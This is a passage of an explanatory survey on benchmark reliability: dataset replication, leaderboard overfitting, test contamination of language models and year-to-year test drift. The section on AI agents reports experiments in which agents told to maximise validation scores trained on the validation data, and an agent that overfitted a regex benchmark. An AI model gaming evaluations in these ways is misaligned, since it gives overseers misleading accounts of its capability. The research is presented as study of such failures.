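Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new ImageNet pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers, so every estimate contained chance error. That error would have made the matched set too hard even if every estimate was unbiased.

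Engstrom and colleagues use coins to illustrate the problem. Pile A contains trick coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. Someone who wants coins from B that match A flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that landed heads every time. The kept coins match those in A on these ten flips, but further flips would show that they are fair coins that landed heads ten times by chance.

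ImageNet's creators had already filtered the old images for quality, while the new candidates from Flickr were unfiltered. If seven or eight workers in ten mark a Flickr candidate as matching its label, its true quality is probably slightly lower than that score, whereas an old ImageNet image with the same score is probably better than the score indicates. This is an example of regression to the mean. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching images on n workers' votes produces a mixture of the intended images and unfiltered ones. With the values they use for illustration, ten workers give a set that is 71% intended and 29% unfiltered.

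Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had been 2 points ahead in the first measurement. The original votes showed the same bias. When the team repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

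"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" estimated how systems would have scored if the new ImageNet images had matched the old ones. Reweighting the new images by votes from 40 workers cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those votes still contain some chance error, and a standard correction for it brought the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model brought it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

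The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. One point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponds to a gain of about 0.9 to 1.1 points on comparable new ones. The corrected result no longer shows that ImageNet gains grow on new images, but the gains still carry over at close to full size.

Engstrom and colleagues can't say what caused the remaining 3.6 points. Their model doesn't account for some workers marking more images than others regardless of what the images show. Workers in 2019 may also have judged images by slightly different standards than the original workers did. Overfitting could have contributed too, but it could have added at most roughly 3.6 points to the average ImageNet score.

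### A hundred and twenty Kaggle competitions

A rebuilt test set may differ from the original. Kaggle's competitions avoid this problem by randomly splitting one test set into a public part, used for the leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Apart from chance, a gap between a system's scores on the two parts should therefore come only from tuning on the public part.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy, plotting every submission's private score against its public score. In 33 of the 34, the fitted line lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The exception was a contest on robots recognising floor surfaces, whose organisers confirmed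 that the public-private split had not been properly random.

"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" also examined only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where tuning was expected to have had the greatest effect. In two of the four largest contests, the line relating public to private scores stayed on the diagonal, where the two are equal. In the other two, it moved by about a percentage point. Public scores in a contest on predicting insurance purchases were about a point too high, on accuracies of around 55%. In a speech recognition contest, private scores were slightly higher than public ones, even though it received 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples, enough for a determined attacker to inflate the public score greatly.

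Two more contests showed large gaps among the top entries. One had a public set of 90 examples. The other had about 4,000, but all were brain recordings from seven people, so, like the test sets built from templates, it held far less independent information than its size suggests. Roelofs and colleagues treat both contests as outliers, but many annual test sets, such as the AIME, are as small as the 90-example set.

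Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the same examples would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Small probabilities were more common than chance predicts in most of the four large contests, and most common among the top submissions. The results for each team's first submission, made before it had seen any score, came closest to what chance predicts. A little adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive. Many teams use the same software, so their submissions' scores rise and fall together. Also, with nearly 200,000 test examples, a gap of a fraction of a point is enough to give a tiny probability.

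Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting typically loses the best submissions less than a point. That is small compared with the differences between most submissions, but it can decide who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest that drew nearly 2,000 participants to work on detecting the Higgs boson. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. The contest had its own scoring formula, so it was not among the 120 that Roelofs and colleagues studied. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses private leaderboards because its creators found that submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones.

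*MS MARCO* (2021) reports a similar check on a leaderboard for search systems. The organisers had every entrant run 45 private queries, and they resampled the queries 1,000 times to see how stable the ranks were. The system that led on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the measure. With only 45 queries and a winner picked from many entries, the leader would be expected to drop some places by chance, even without any tuning.

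### Gains that vanished for other reasons

In 2021, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that re-examined evaluations in different parts of machine learning (*Are We Learning Yet?*). They found little or no overfitting from repeated use of the test sets for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, ImageNet, SQuAD, the Netflix Prize for film recommendations and the Kaggle competitions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification, and they warn that overfitting may be worse on tests where systems predict a number.

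Many published gains still disappeared when retested, often because they had been measured against a weak older method. In recommender systems, carefully tuned matrix factorisation, a simple method, beat all the newer ones. In one retrieval comparison, a method from 2004 beat every neural approach published up to 2019. In deep metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two items are, the best methods were nearly tied once researchers gave them all the same network and amount of tuning.

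If a new system beats a badly tuned old one by 3 points this year, it will probably do so again next year, because the old one is still badly tuned. The gain can therefore look robust from one year to the next, and it disappears only when somebody spends a few days tuning the old system.

Differences in scoring software can also create a gain. Changing the BLEU settings can move a translation score by up to 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one public translation leaderboard were 0.14 points apart.

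### Why reuse did so little harm

Similarity between systems is one explanation. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Horia Mania and colleagues counted the images on which each pair of 66 ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong. The average pair matched on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent.

Chance affects the scores of similar systems in mostly the same way, so scoring one more of them adds little to the risk of a misleading result. With 50,000 images and systems that are 75.6% accurate, the ordinary bound implies that developers could score about 257,000 systems fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score is within 1 percentage point of the system's true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold.

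When a team uses earlier scores to design new systems, the benefit could be much larger, but the proof assumes that all the systems the team might have built are similar, and nobody can check that. However, Mania and colleagues found high similarity throughout two large automated searches for better CIFAR-10 models, which suggests that ordinary searches stay within a narrow range of systems.

Another explanation considers how much developers could have learned from the test set. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine an expert who knew everything about the field when the test set was created and then fell asleep. On waking, the expert must rebuild a modern system from written instructions. Anything the field has since learned from the test set can reach the expert only through those instructions, so if they are short, the system can't have absorbed much about individual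 test images.

This turns into a bound by counting. Instructions of b bits can describe at most 2^b different systems, and the expert's choice of system for each possible text was fixed before anyone saw the test set. The bound for systems fixed in advance therefore applies, however many systems people really tried. For a system with error rate L_S on N test images, the true error L_D satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

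L_D ≤ L_S + √( 2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × (b + log₂(C/δ)) / N )

C is the longest description allowed, and p is the value of the whole right-hand side, so the equation has to be solved for p.

Arora and Zhang calculated this bound for ResNet-152, whose first five guesses missed the correct label on 4.49% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They described the model to an expert who knows only techniques older than the test set. The expert understands "train with momentum 0.9" but needs a full explanation of batch normalization, which came later and may owe its popularity to its ImageNet scores. Counting one bit per character of English, the description took 426 bits. With C = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, log₂(C/δ) is 16.6, and solving the equation gives p = 7.39%, so years of reuse can have hidden at most 2.9 points of ResNet-152's error.

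The limit depends on how the bits are counted. The count of 426 bits assumes that the expert already knows AlexNet, whose designers seem to have developed it on an earlier ImageNet set. Without that assumption, the description takes 729 bits and the limit is 8.49%. Counting ten bits per word gives limits of 7.89% with the assumption and 9.49% without it. All these limits are far more useful than the general bound for adaptive scoring, which gives no meaningful limit after thousands of trials, but they are still too loose to establish a ranking. For example, DenseNet-264 had an error of 5.29% and a limit of 8.08%, so the bound can't show that it is really worse than ResNet-152.

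### When AI agents do the searching

All the evidence so far comes from human researchers, who work slowly and get bored. An AI agent can try hundreds of variants without a break. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) used the idea of short descriptions to test whether such a search spoils a test set. Unlike people, who can't forget what they have seen, a fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier run except what its prompt contains.

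They used Claude Opus on eight tasks, including classifying images, modelling text and predicting income from census data. Each task had a validation set, which the agent was scored on, and a holdout set of the same size, which it never saw. The sets for the seven tasks other than text modelling had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples each. The main experiment went as follows:

1. An "explorer" agent edits training code, trains a model, receives its validation score and tries again, for up to several hundred rounds.
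2. Whenever the explorer reaches a new best score, a "compressor" agent summarises the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A fresh "reproducer" agent gets only that summary and the training data, and builds its own model.

Validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks. The explorers reached 41 new best scores. For 38 of these, reproducers given a 32-token summary came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out important details. Reproducers given no summary only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the gains came from the summaries.

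Bertran and colleagues also reran the search with a strict version of the Ladder. After each attempt, the only feedback the explorer received was whether it had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, it matched or slightly outperformed the explorer that received full scores. On the five classification tasks, the validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins.

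Those margins also come from counting. If seven of 50 attempts are improvements, and the first attempt always counts as one, the other six can fall in about 14 million patterns. Allowing for all these patterns widens the margin for 5,000 examples from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper formula for classification reduced the actual margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

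The explorer agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, let them read the validation examples, and on several tasks made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. Many explorers then trained on the validation examples. Of 102 new best scores, 38 were more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers given a 128-token summary failed to match the explorer in all 38 of these cases, and in only six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short description is therefore a good warning sign of overfitting, at least when it is this blatant.

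The reassuring result holds for large sets whose examples the agent can't read. It is weaker evidence about a small annual set after its release, when an agent can open the file of questions and answers. Claude also differs from Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert because it has learned from years of papers which recipes do well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have memorised some of the validation data. They note that it improved gradually instead of starting at its best, but say that data collected after its training would give a more direct test.

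In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the engineer Luu describes leaving an agent to work for a month on a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. Luu told it not to overfit but did not supervise it. The resulting engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading engine on the benchmark suite the agent had worked with. On a different suite it was about ten times slower, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting. This is a single case, and the second suite contained a different kind of search, which may explain part of the slowdown. But it shows that telling an agent not to overfit is a weak safeguard.

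### Rankings and levels

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle and similarity studies, draws on this work to argue that benchmarks produce reliable rankings but not reliable accuracy figures. A system that scores 83% on ImageNet won't score 83% on another set of photographs, but it will probably still beat one that scored 78% on ImageNet.

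The strongest evidence that rankings carry over to new data comes from *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), which built a data set of noisy web images as large as ImageNet but designed to be unlike it. The main ImageNet-era architectures, trained on it from scratch, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Because of the retraining, this result tests the method rather than one trained copy of it, which is closer to what a researcher wants to know when deciding whether to adopt an idea.

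Hardt's rule describes the order of systems better than the size of their gains. On the new CIFAR-10 images, one network's 4-point lead over a standard ResNet became 8 points, and a harder or easier test set can enlarge or shrink a gain without changing the order. The rule also fails among the top systems, which are so nearly equal that PNASNet could drop from first place to third. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, so there is almost no difference left to rank. Much of the evidence for stable rankings comes from a small group of researchers who often work together.

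Hardt is much less confident about language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summed up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Language model rankings often combine many tasks, and Hardt notes in the essay that adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the strongest ones. Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and these graders favour their own answers.

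Hardt also worries about the training data. Every ImageNet competitor trained on the same known images, whereas language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect. A weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before scoring it, so that differences in earlier training matter less.

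## Test questions that reached the training data

Many test questions are on the web, often with worked solutions, so they can end up in the text that language models learn from. A model trained on text that includes last year's questions may recall the answers instead of working them out. Its score will then fall on new questions, even if nobody tuned it on the old ones. This contamination is harder to measure than test-set reuse because most developers keep their training data private.

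### How the questions get in

The simplest way for test questions to reach the training data is as word-for-word copies. Developers of mathematical models often train on public collections of old contest problems, which can include nearly all the problems from some years. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) took 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and removed those that overlapped with its training collection, DAPO, or its validation set. Only 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023 remained, compared with all 60 from 2024 and 2025 and 14 of the 15 from 2026.

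Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish their data, for problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. The search used a 25-word passage from the middle of each problem. Of the 219 problems long enough to check, 77 had a word-for-word match. Only about 7% had a match in a large sample of ordinary web text, so most of the copies probably came from the mathematical material that developers add on purpose.

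Paraphrased test questions are harder to find than exact copies. A textbook may print a contest problem with different names, or a forum may discuss its solution without quoting it. A search for the exact words misses both, though the method and sometimes the answer are the same. Balunovic and colleagues argue that altering old problems reduces contamination but doesn't remove it, since the altered versions still require the same reasoning.

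Programming benchmarks have a similar weakness. Their creators often take tasks from public software projects, where the code contains the correct fix and the release notes may describe it.

Even a new test question can closely resemble one already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and found eight in similar form, six of them on the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange. They found only one such problem from HMMT 2025. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the researchers judge that they did not affect the overall results.

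A model's knowledge cutoff, the stated end date of its training text, is an imperfect guide to what it was trained on. Developers often build several releases on one expensive base model and train each release further, which can include material newer than the cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a cutoff of January 2025 but which Google released in February 2026. The 2025 International Physics Olympiad took place between those dates, in July 2025.

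### Why the old year's score runs high

Old questions have had time to spread across the web and into training collections, and new ones have not. Suppose a model would solve a share p of the questions by reasoning, and training has also given it the answers to a random share m of them. Its expected score is

p + m(1 − p)

Contamination inflates the scores of weak and middling models more than those of strong ones. A model that can solve half the questions and has memorized 30% of the answers scores 65%, which is 15 points too high, while one that can solve 90% and has memorized the same share scores 93%, only 3 points too high.

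Its effect on the gain of model A over model B is the difference between the two inflations:

b = m_A(1 − p_A) − m_B(1 − p_B)

Contamination can shrink the measured gap between two models, or reverse their order if it affects one more than the other. Suppose model A can solve 60% of the questions and model B 50%. If both have memorized 30% of the answers, they score 72% and 65%, so A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. If only B has memorized them, B leads by 5 points. On the next year's questions, A leads by 10 points in both cases.

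### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

The best-known measurement comes from Balunovic and colleagues, who compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which was widely available online, with their scores on AIME 2025. A plain comparison would mix contamination with any change in difficulty, so they used the scores of human contestants to separate the two. The method works as follows:

1. Find the percentile of human contestants that matches the model's score on the 2025 contest.
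2. Look up what contestants at the same percentile scored in 2024.
3. Treat that as the model's expected score for 2024, and compare it with the actual one.

In an invented example, a model scores 82% on the 2024 contest and 60% on the 2025 contest. Contestants at the 97th percentile score 67% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, so 7 points of the model's 22-point drop come from the 2024 paper being easier. The other 15 points suggest contamination.

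Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, beat its prediction by about 40 points. It scored 33% on AIME 2025, so if the two exams were equally hard, a 40-point excess would mean it had memorized the answers to about 60% of the 2024 questions. On AIME 2024, it would have had a false lead of 20 to 30 points over a less contaminated model.

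On HMMT the excess was much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that training collections are less likely to contain HMMT problems because the contest is less famous. The same models were tested on both contests, so if they had simply been worse at the newer 2025 problems, their HMMT scores should have shown it too.

The correction assumes that an exam that is harder for people is harder for models by the same amount. Models have their own weak areas, though. Across the 2025 contests, the models Balunovic and colleagues tested averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics. That difference alone matters little, since replacing three number theory problems with three combinatorics problems would lower the average by about 2 points. But there may be many other reasons why a problem is harder for models than for people, or the reverse.

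Chance also affects scores when a test has only 30 questions a year. The number of models that beat the prediction is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions. If the 2024 test happened to suit language models, most of their scores would have risen together. Chance could plausibly explain an excess of 10 points, but not one of 40 points for a single model.

Some of the models came out after February 2025 and may have trained on the AIME 2025 problems. Their 2025 scores would then be too high as well, and the comparison would understate their contamination.

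### Other explanations for the drop

A lower score on new questions doesn't by itself show contamination. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 from 2025. All nine did worse on the 2025 problems. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty, so the models may have memorised answers to the older problems, or the 2025 problems may have been harder than the earlier average.

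In one model, the drop came from unfinished answers. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and stopped it after 10,000 tokens.

| | AIME 1983–2024 (200 problems) | AIME 2025 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 58.5% | 36.7% |
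| Share of answers that finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when the answer finished | 90.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy when it did not | 6.6% | 0% |

When the model finished its reasoning on a 2025 problem, it was always right. Oladri and colleagues conclude that the new problems were harder or less familiar, and that memorised answers were not the main cause of the drop. But a model that half remembers a solution may finish its reasoning sooner, in which case contamination would raise the share of answers it finishes on old problems. The 2025 figures also come from only 30 questions, so the drop of 22 points has a 95% margin of about 19 points either way.

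Scores drop much less on some exams. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, tested 17 models on JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Accuracy was lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2019 to 2024 exams by 5.3 points for GPT-5, 4.7 for o3 and 4.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, 8.1 points, while eight of the open models did slightly better on the 2025 exam. They conclude that any overlap with training data had a modest effect.

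Chance could explain even those drops. The 2025 set has 190 entries but only about 95 different questions, each in English and Hindi. A score near 80% therefore has a standard error of about 4 points, and GPT-5's drop is little more than that. The true effect could be zero or twice the measured drop.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had experts grade proofs by three models for 145 problems from proof-writing contests from 2022 to 2025. All three models scored lower on problems published after their knowledge cutoffs. Ma and colleagues say this could be due to contamination or to a weaker ability to handle unfamiliar problems, and they don't choose between them.

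AIME 2026 is a cleaner test for models released before February of that year, but the evidence from it is thin. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.3% on AIME 2026 and had a starting score of 10.2% on AIME 2024. The difference is one or two questions out of 30 and isn't corrected for difficulty, so it is too weak to show contamination.

Extra training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 by 12.5 points to 17.8%, on questions written more than a year after the model's release. It also raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's score on HMMT 2026 from 31.9% to 39.4%. Memorised test questions are very unlikely to explain either rise.

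### Whether the order of the models changes

Contamination distorts a ranking most when models were trained on different amounts of the test. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) shows this with 208 questions whose answers became known on particular dates. Every model with enough questions on both sides of its training cutoff was more accurate on those settled before it, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the widest gap, was right on 70% of the 156 questions settled before its cutoff and 44% of the 52 settled afterwards.

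Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Pro each got just over 63% of all 208 questions right. But Sonnet's training cutoff was seven months later, so its training data could have included the answers to 156 of the questions, compared with 91 for Gemini Pro. The tie is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data. The models' ranking on the full set and their ranking on the 94 clean questions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.53. Some of the difference between the rankings is due to chance, because 94 questions are too few to separate models of similar quality.

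Scores are more stable in mathematics. The MathArena team behind the AIME comparison has since retired its contest benchmarks, partly because of contamination, and now builds new question sets from recent research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's scores on question sets from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent". The models work without internet access because the papers containing the answers are public.

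The ranking of five models changed little across the August, September and October 2026 sets of ArXivMath, a benchmark of research questions with exact answers that is usually renewed each month. GPT-6.1 Sol came first, Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth and DeepSeek V4.1 fifth every time, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon changed places. Scores varied more than ranks, with Kimi K3.1 Pro falling from 64% in September to 46% in October.

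### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and passes if its version satisfies hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted scores on it with most major model releases.

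In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tasks and leaked solutions. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). The most common fault was a test that rejected correct repairs because they differed in some detail from the original, such as the name of a new function that the task description never mentions.

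To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task, varying its approach over up to 15 rounds. A separate model judged whether their replies contained details they could only have learned in training, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given those details away. All three models could reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

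Flawed tests and leaked solutions make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a function name that nobody could guess, a model that has seen the original repair can pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled a project's release notes, which named a setting that the hidden tests required. The model may not have relied on memory for all 31, but together they are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

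OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks that also come from software projects. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. When OpenAI later audited these tasks, the best score on the 731 public ones had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that began with an automated filter, which marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 of the 731 tasks as broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

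This time the reason was faulty tasks, not leaks. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Strict tests lower the scores of good models and lax tests raise the scores of poor ones, so both can distort a gain even if no model has seen the answers.

### How to detect contamination

Researchers can look for contamination without access to a model's training data by comparing its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. But scores can drop because the newer questions are harder, and an easier new exam can hide contamination in the old one. Converting scores to human percentiles helps correct for difficulty only where many people take the same exam. The comparison also fails if later training included the "new" questions or if close versions of them were already online.

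Researchers can also test directly whether a model has memorized a question by giving it the first part and seeing if it completes the rest. A study by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, which Anand cites, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the words in each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. It could complete almost none of the problems published after its training cutoff.

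Anand checked how often this test goes wrong by giving each of seven models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words and comparing the model's continuation with the real ending. A problem was flagged if the two scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026 served as a control, since few if any of the models could have seen them.

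False alarms were common when little of the question was left to complete. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test flagged 31.5% of MATH-500 problems with eight words or fewer remaining and 5.5% of those with at least 25. A reader who has seen most of a problem can often guess how it ends, and many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". The models completed 8.6% of AIME problems exactly when given 80% of the text, although memory could explain few or none of these completions. They completed none exactly when given 60% or less.

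Anand's remedy was to compare each model with models from other developers or families on the same question. If unrelated models can also complete it, it is probably predictable. These are some of the results when the models received 60% of each problem:

| Model | MATH-500 problems flagged | Still flagged after comparison with other families | AIME 2025–2026 problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
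| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 9.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still stands out after the comparison, so the test does detect something real, but it probably also misses a good deal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose reasoning often failed to finish, was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had completed more than half of MATH-500 from memory. The later model showed almost none of that recall. Further training may have removed its ability to recite the questions while leaving some of the benefit of having seen them. Anand treats this as a likely but unproven miss. A clean result on a completion test is therefore weak evidence that a model's score is clean, and a flagged question doesn't show how many points the model gained from it.

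Testing models on a newly written parallel set measures the gain more directly. GSM8K is a popular set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write a new set, GSM1k, to match its style and difficulty. Some families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had learned the old set too closely. The strongest models scored about the same on both.

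Parallel sets also have limits. The writers may make the new questions slightly harder without noticing, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, and the score gap will then look like contamination. A model that can solve nearly all the questions anyway can show no gap even if it has memorised the old set, because memorising could barely raise its score. Once the new questions are public, they can enter the next model's training data, so a parallel set works best the first time researchers use it.

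## Changes in the test from one year to the next

A method can be truly better than its rival on one year's test material and no better on the next year's. The term a(t) stands for the part of a gain that is specific to one year's material. Unlike sampling error, it doesn't shrink as the test set grows. Testing two translation systems on a million sentences of legal text would show very precisely how they compare on legal text, but little about how they compare on news.

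Difficulty that both systems share cancels out of a gain, as in Zouhar and colleagues' model, but the year's material can still suit one system better than the other. If c(m, t) is the number of points by which the material of year t raises or lowers system m's score beyond that shared effect, then

a(t) = c(A, t) − c(B, t)

A test that is harder for everyone therefore lowers the scores and keeps the order, as in this invented case:

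| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 70 |
| System B | 76 | 66 |
| Gain of A over B | 4 | 4 |

A test that suits one system better than the other can change the order:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 70 |
| System B | 76 | 73 |
| Gain of A over B | 4 | −3 |

System A loses 10 points in both cases, so someone who follows only A's score can't tell them apart. Real tests usually combine the two kinds of change. A harder test set can also widen or narrow the gap in points between systems without changing their order, as the rebuilt image tests did.

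If a(t) is typically 1.5 points from zero, the gain will typically change by 2.1 points (1.5 × √2) from one year to the next, however many questions each set contains.

### The mix of material

Most test sets combine several kinds of material, and a gain on the whole set is a weighted average of the gains on each kind:

gain in year t = w₁(t) × g₁ + w₂(t) × g₂ + …

where g₁ is the gain on material of kind 1 and w₁(t) is that kind's share of the set in year t. Suppose system A beats B by 4 points on news and loses by 2 points on transcribed speech. If three quarters of the set is news, A leads by 2.5 points. If only a quarter is, B leads by half a point, though neither system has changed on either kind of text.

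WMT often changes the mix of texts and languages in its test. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's material as longer than before, partly from video transcripts, and translated into a wider variety of languages. The choice of languages alone can determine how large a gain looks, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro's over GemTrans.

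The choice of tasks has the same effect on benchmarks that average several of them. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked 55 models on every possible selection of tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models ranked first. Almost 60 of the 70 selections gave a different top three. Many of the 55 models were variants of one architecture, so their averages were probably close, and the rankings would have changed less if the models' scores had differed more.

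The ranking of document-reading software also depends on the type of page. Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, tested 16 models that turn images of pages into text, using a benchmark with nine types of page. Between pairs of page types, the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.48. A model called dots.ocr came first on the whole benchmark but tenth on academic papers. Some of this variation is chance, because each type covers only part of the 1,355 pages. Rankings on the original digital pages and on scans of the same pages had a tau of 0.80, but dots.ocr still fell from first place to sixth on the scans.

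### Name taggers, 24 years later

When a text was written can matter as much as what kind of text it is. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2023) studied this with the CoNLL 2003 shared task on finding names in news text. The task's English test set consists almost entirely of Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 1996, and researchers had competed on it for nearly 20 years.

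Liu and Ritter built a new test set from Reuters articles published in December 2020, on the same three days of the month as the articles in the old set. They matched the old set's length, about 46,500 words and punctuation marks, and labelled the names by hand. To check that their labelling followed the original style, they mixed in old articles, and their labels on these agreed closely with the originals. They then trained more than 20 taggers on the original training data, five times each with different random seeds, and compared their F1 scores on both test sets. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the tagger found.

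One neural tagger from 2016 had an F1 score 20% lower on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones, and a 2005 tagger from Stanford lost 13%. Flair and ELMo, two strong methods from 2018, each lost between 5% and 6% and fell seven places in the ranking. Five models scored 0.6% to 1.1% higher on the 2020 articles: RoBERTa-Large, the three-billion-parameter version of T5, Longformer, LUKE and a version of RoBERTa with extra training on news. All five are transformers, the architecture used in today's language models, and were trained on large text collections that ran to 2018 or 2019.

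Liu and Ritter considered two explanations for the losses, overfitting to the 1996 test set and the passage of time. They give three reasons for blaming time:

- One extra point on the 1996 set went with 2.7 extra points on the 2020 set. If years of tuning had produced much of the progress on the old set, progress on the new one should have been smaller.
- They divided the original articles at random into new training, development and test sets, and retrained the taggers. Nearly all scored as well as before or slightly better, whereas overfitted taggers should have done worse on different 1996 articles.
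- Flair and ELMo lost less when they had learned from more recent text.

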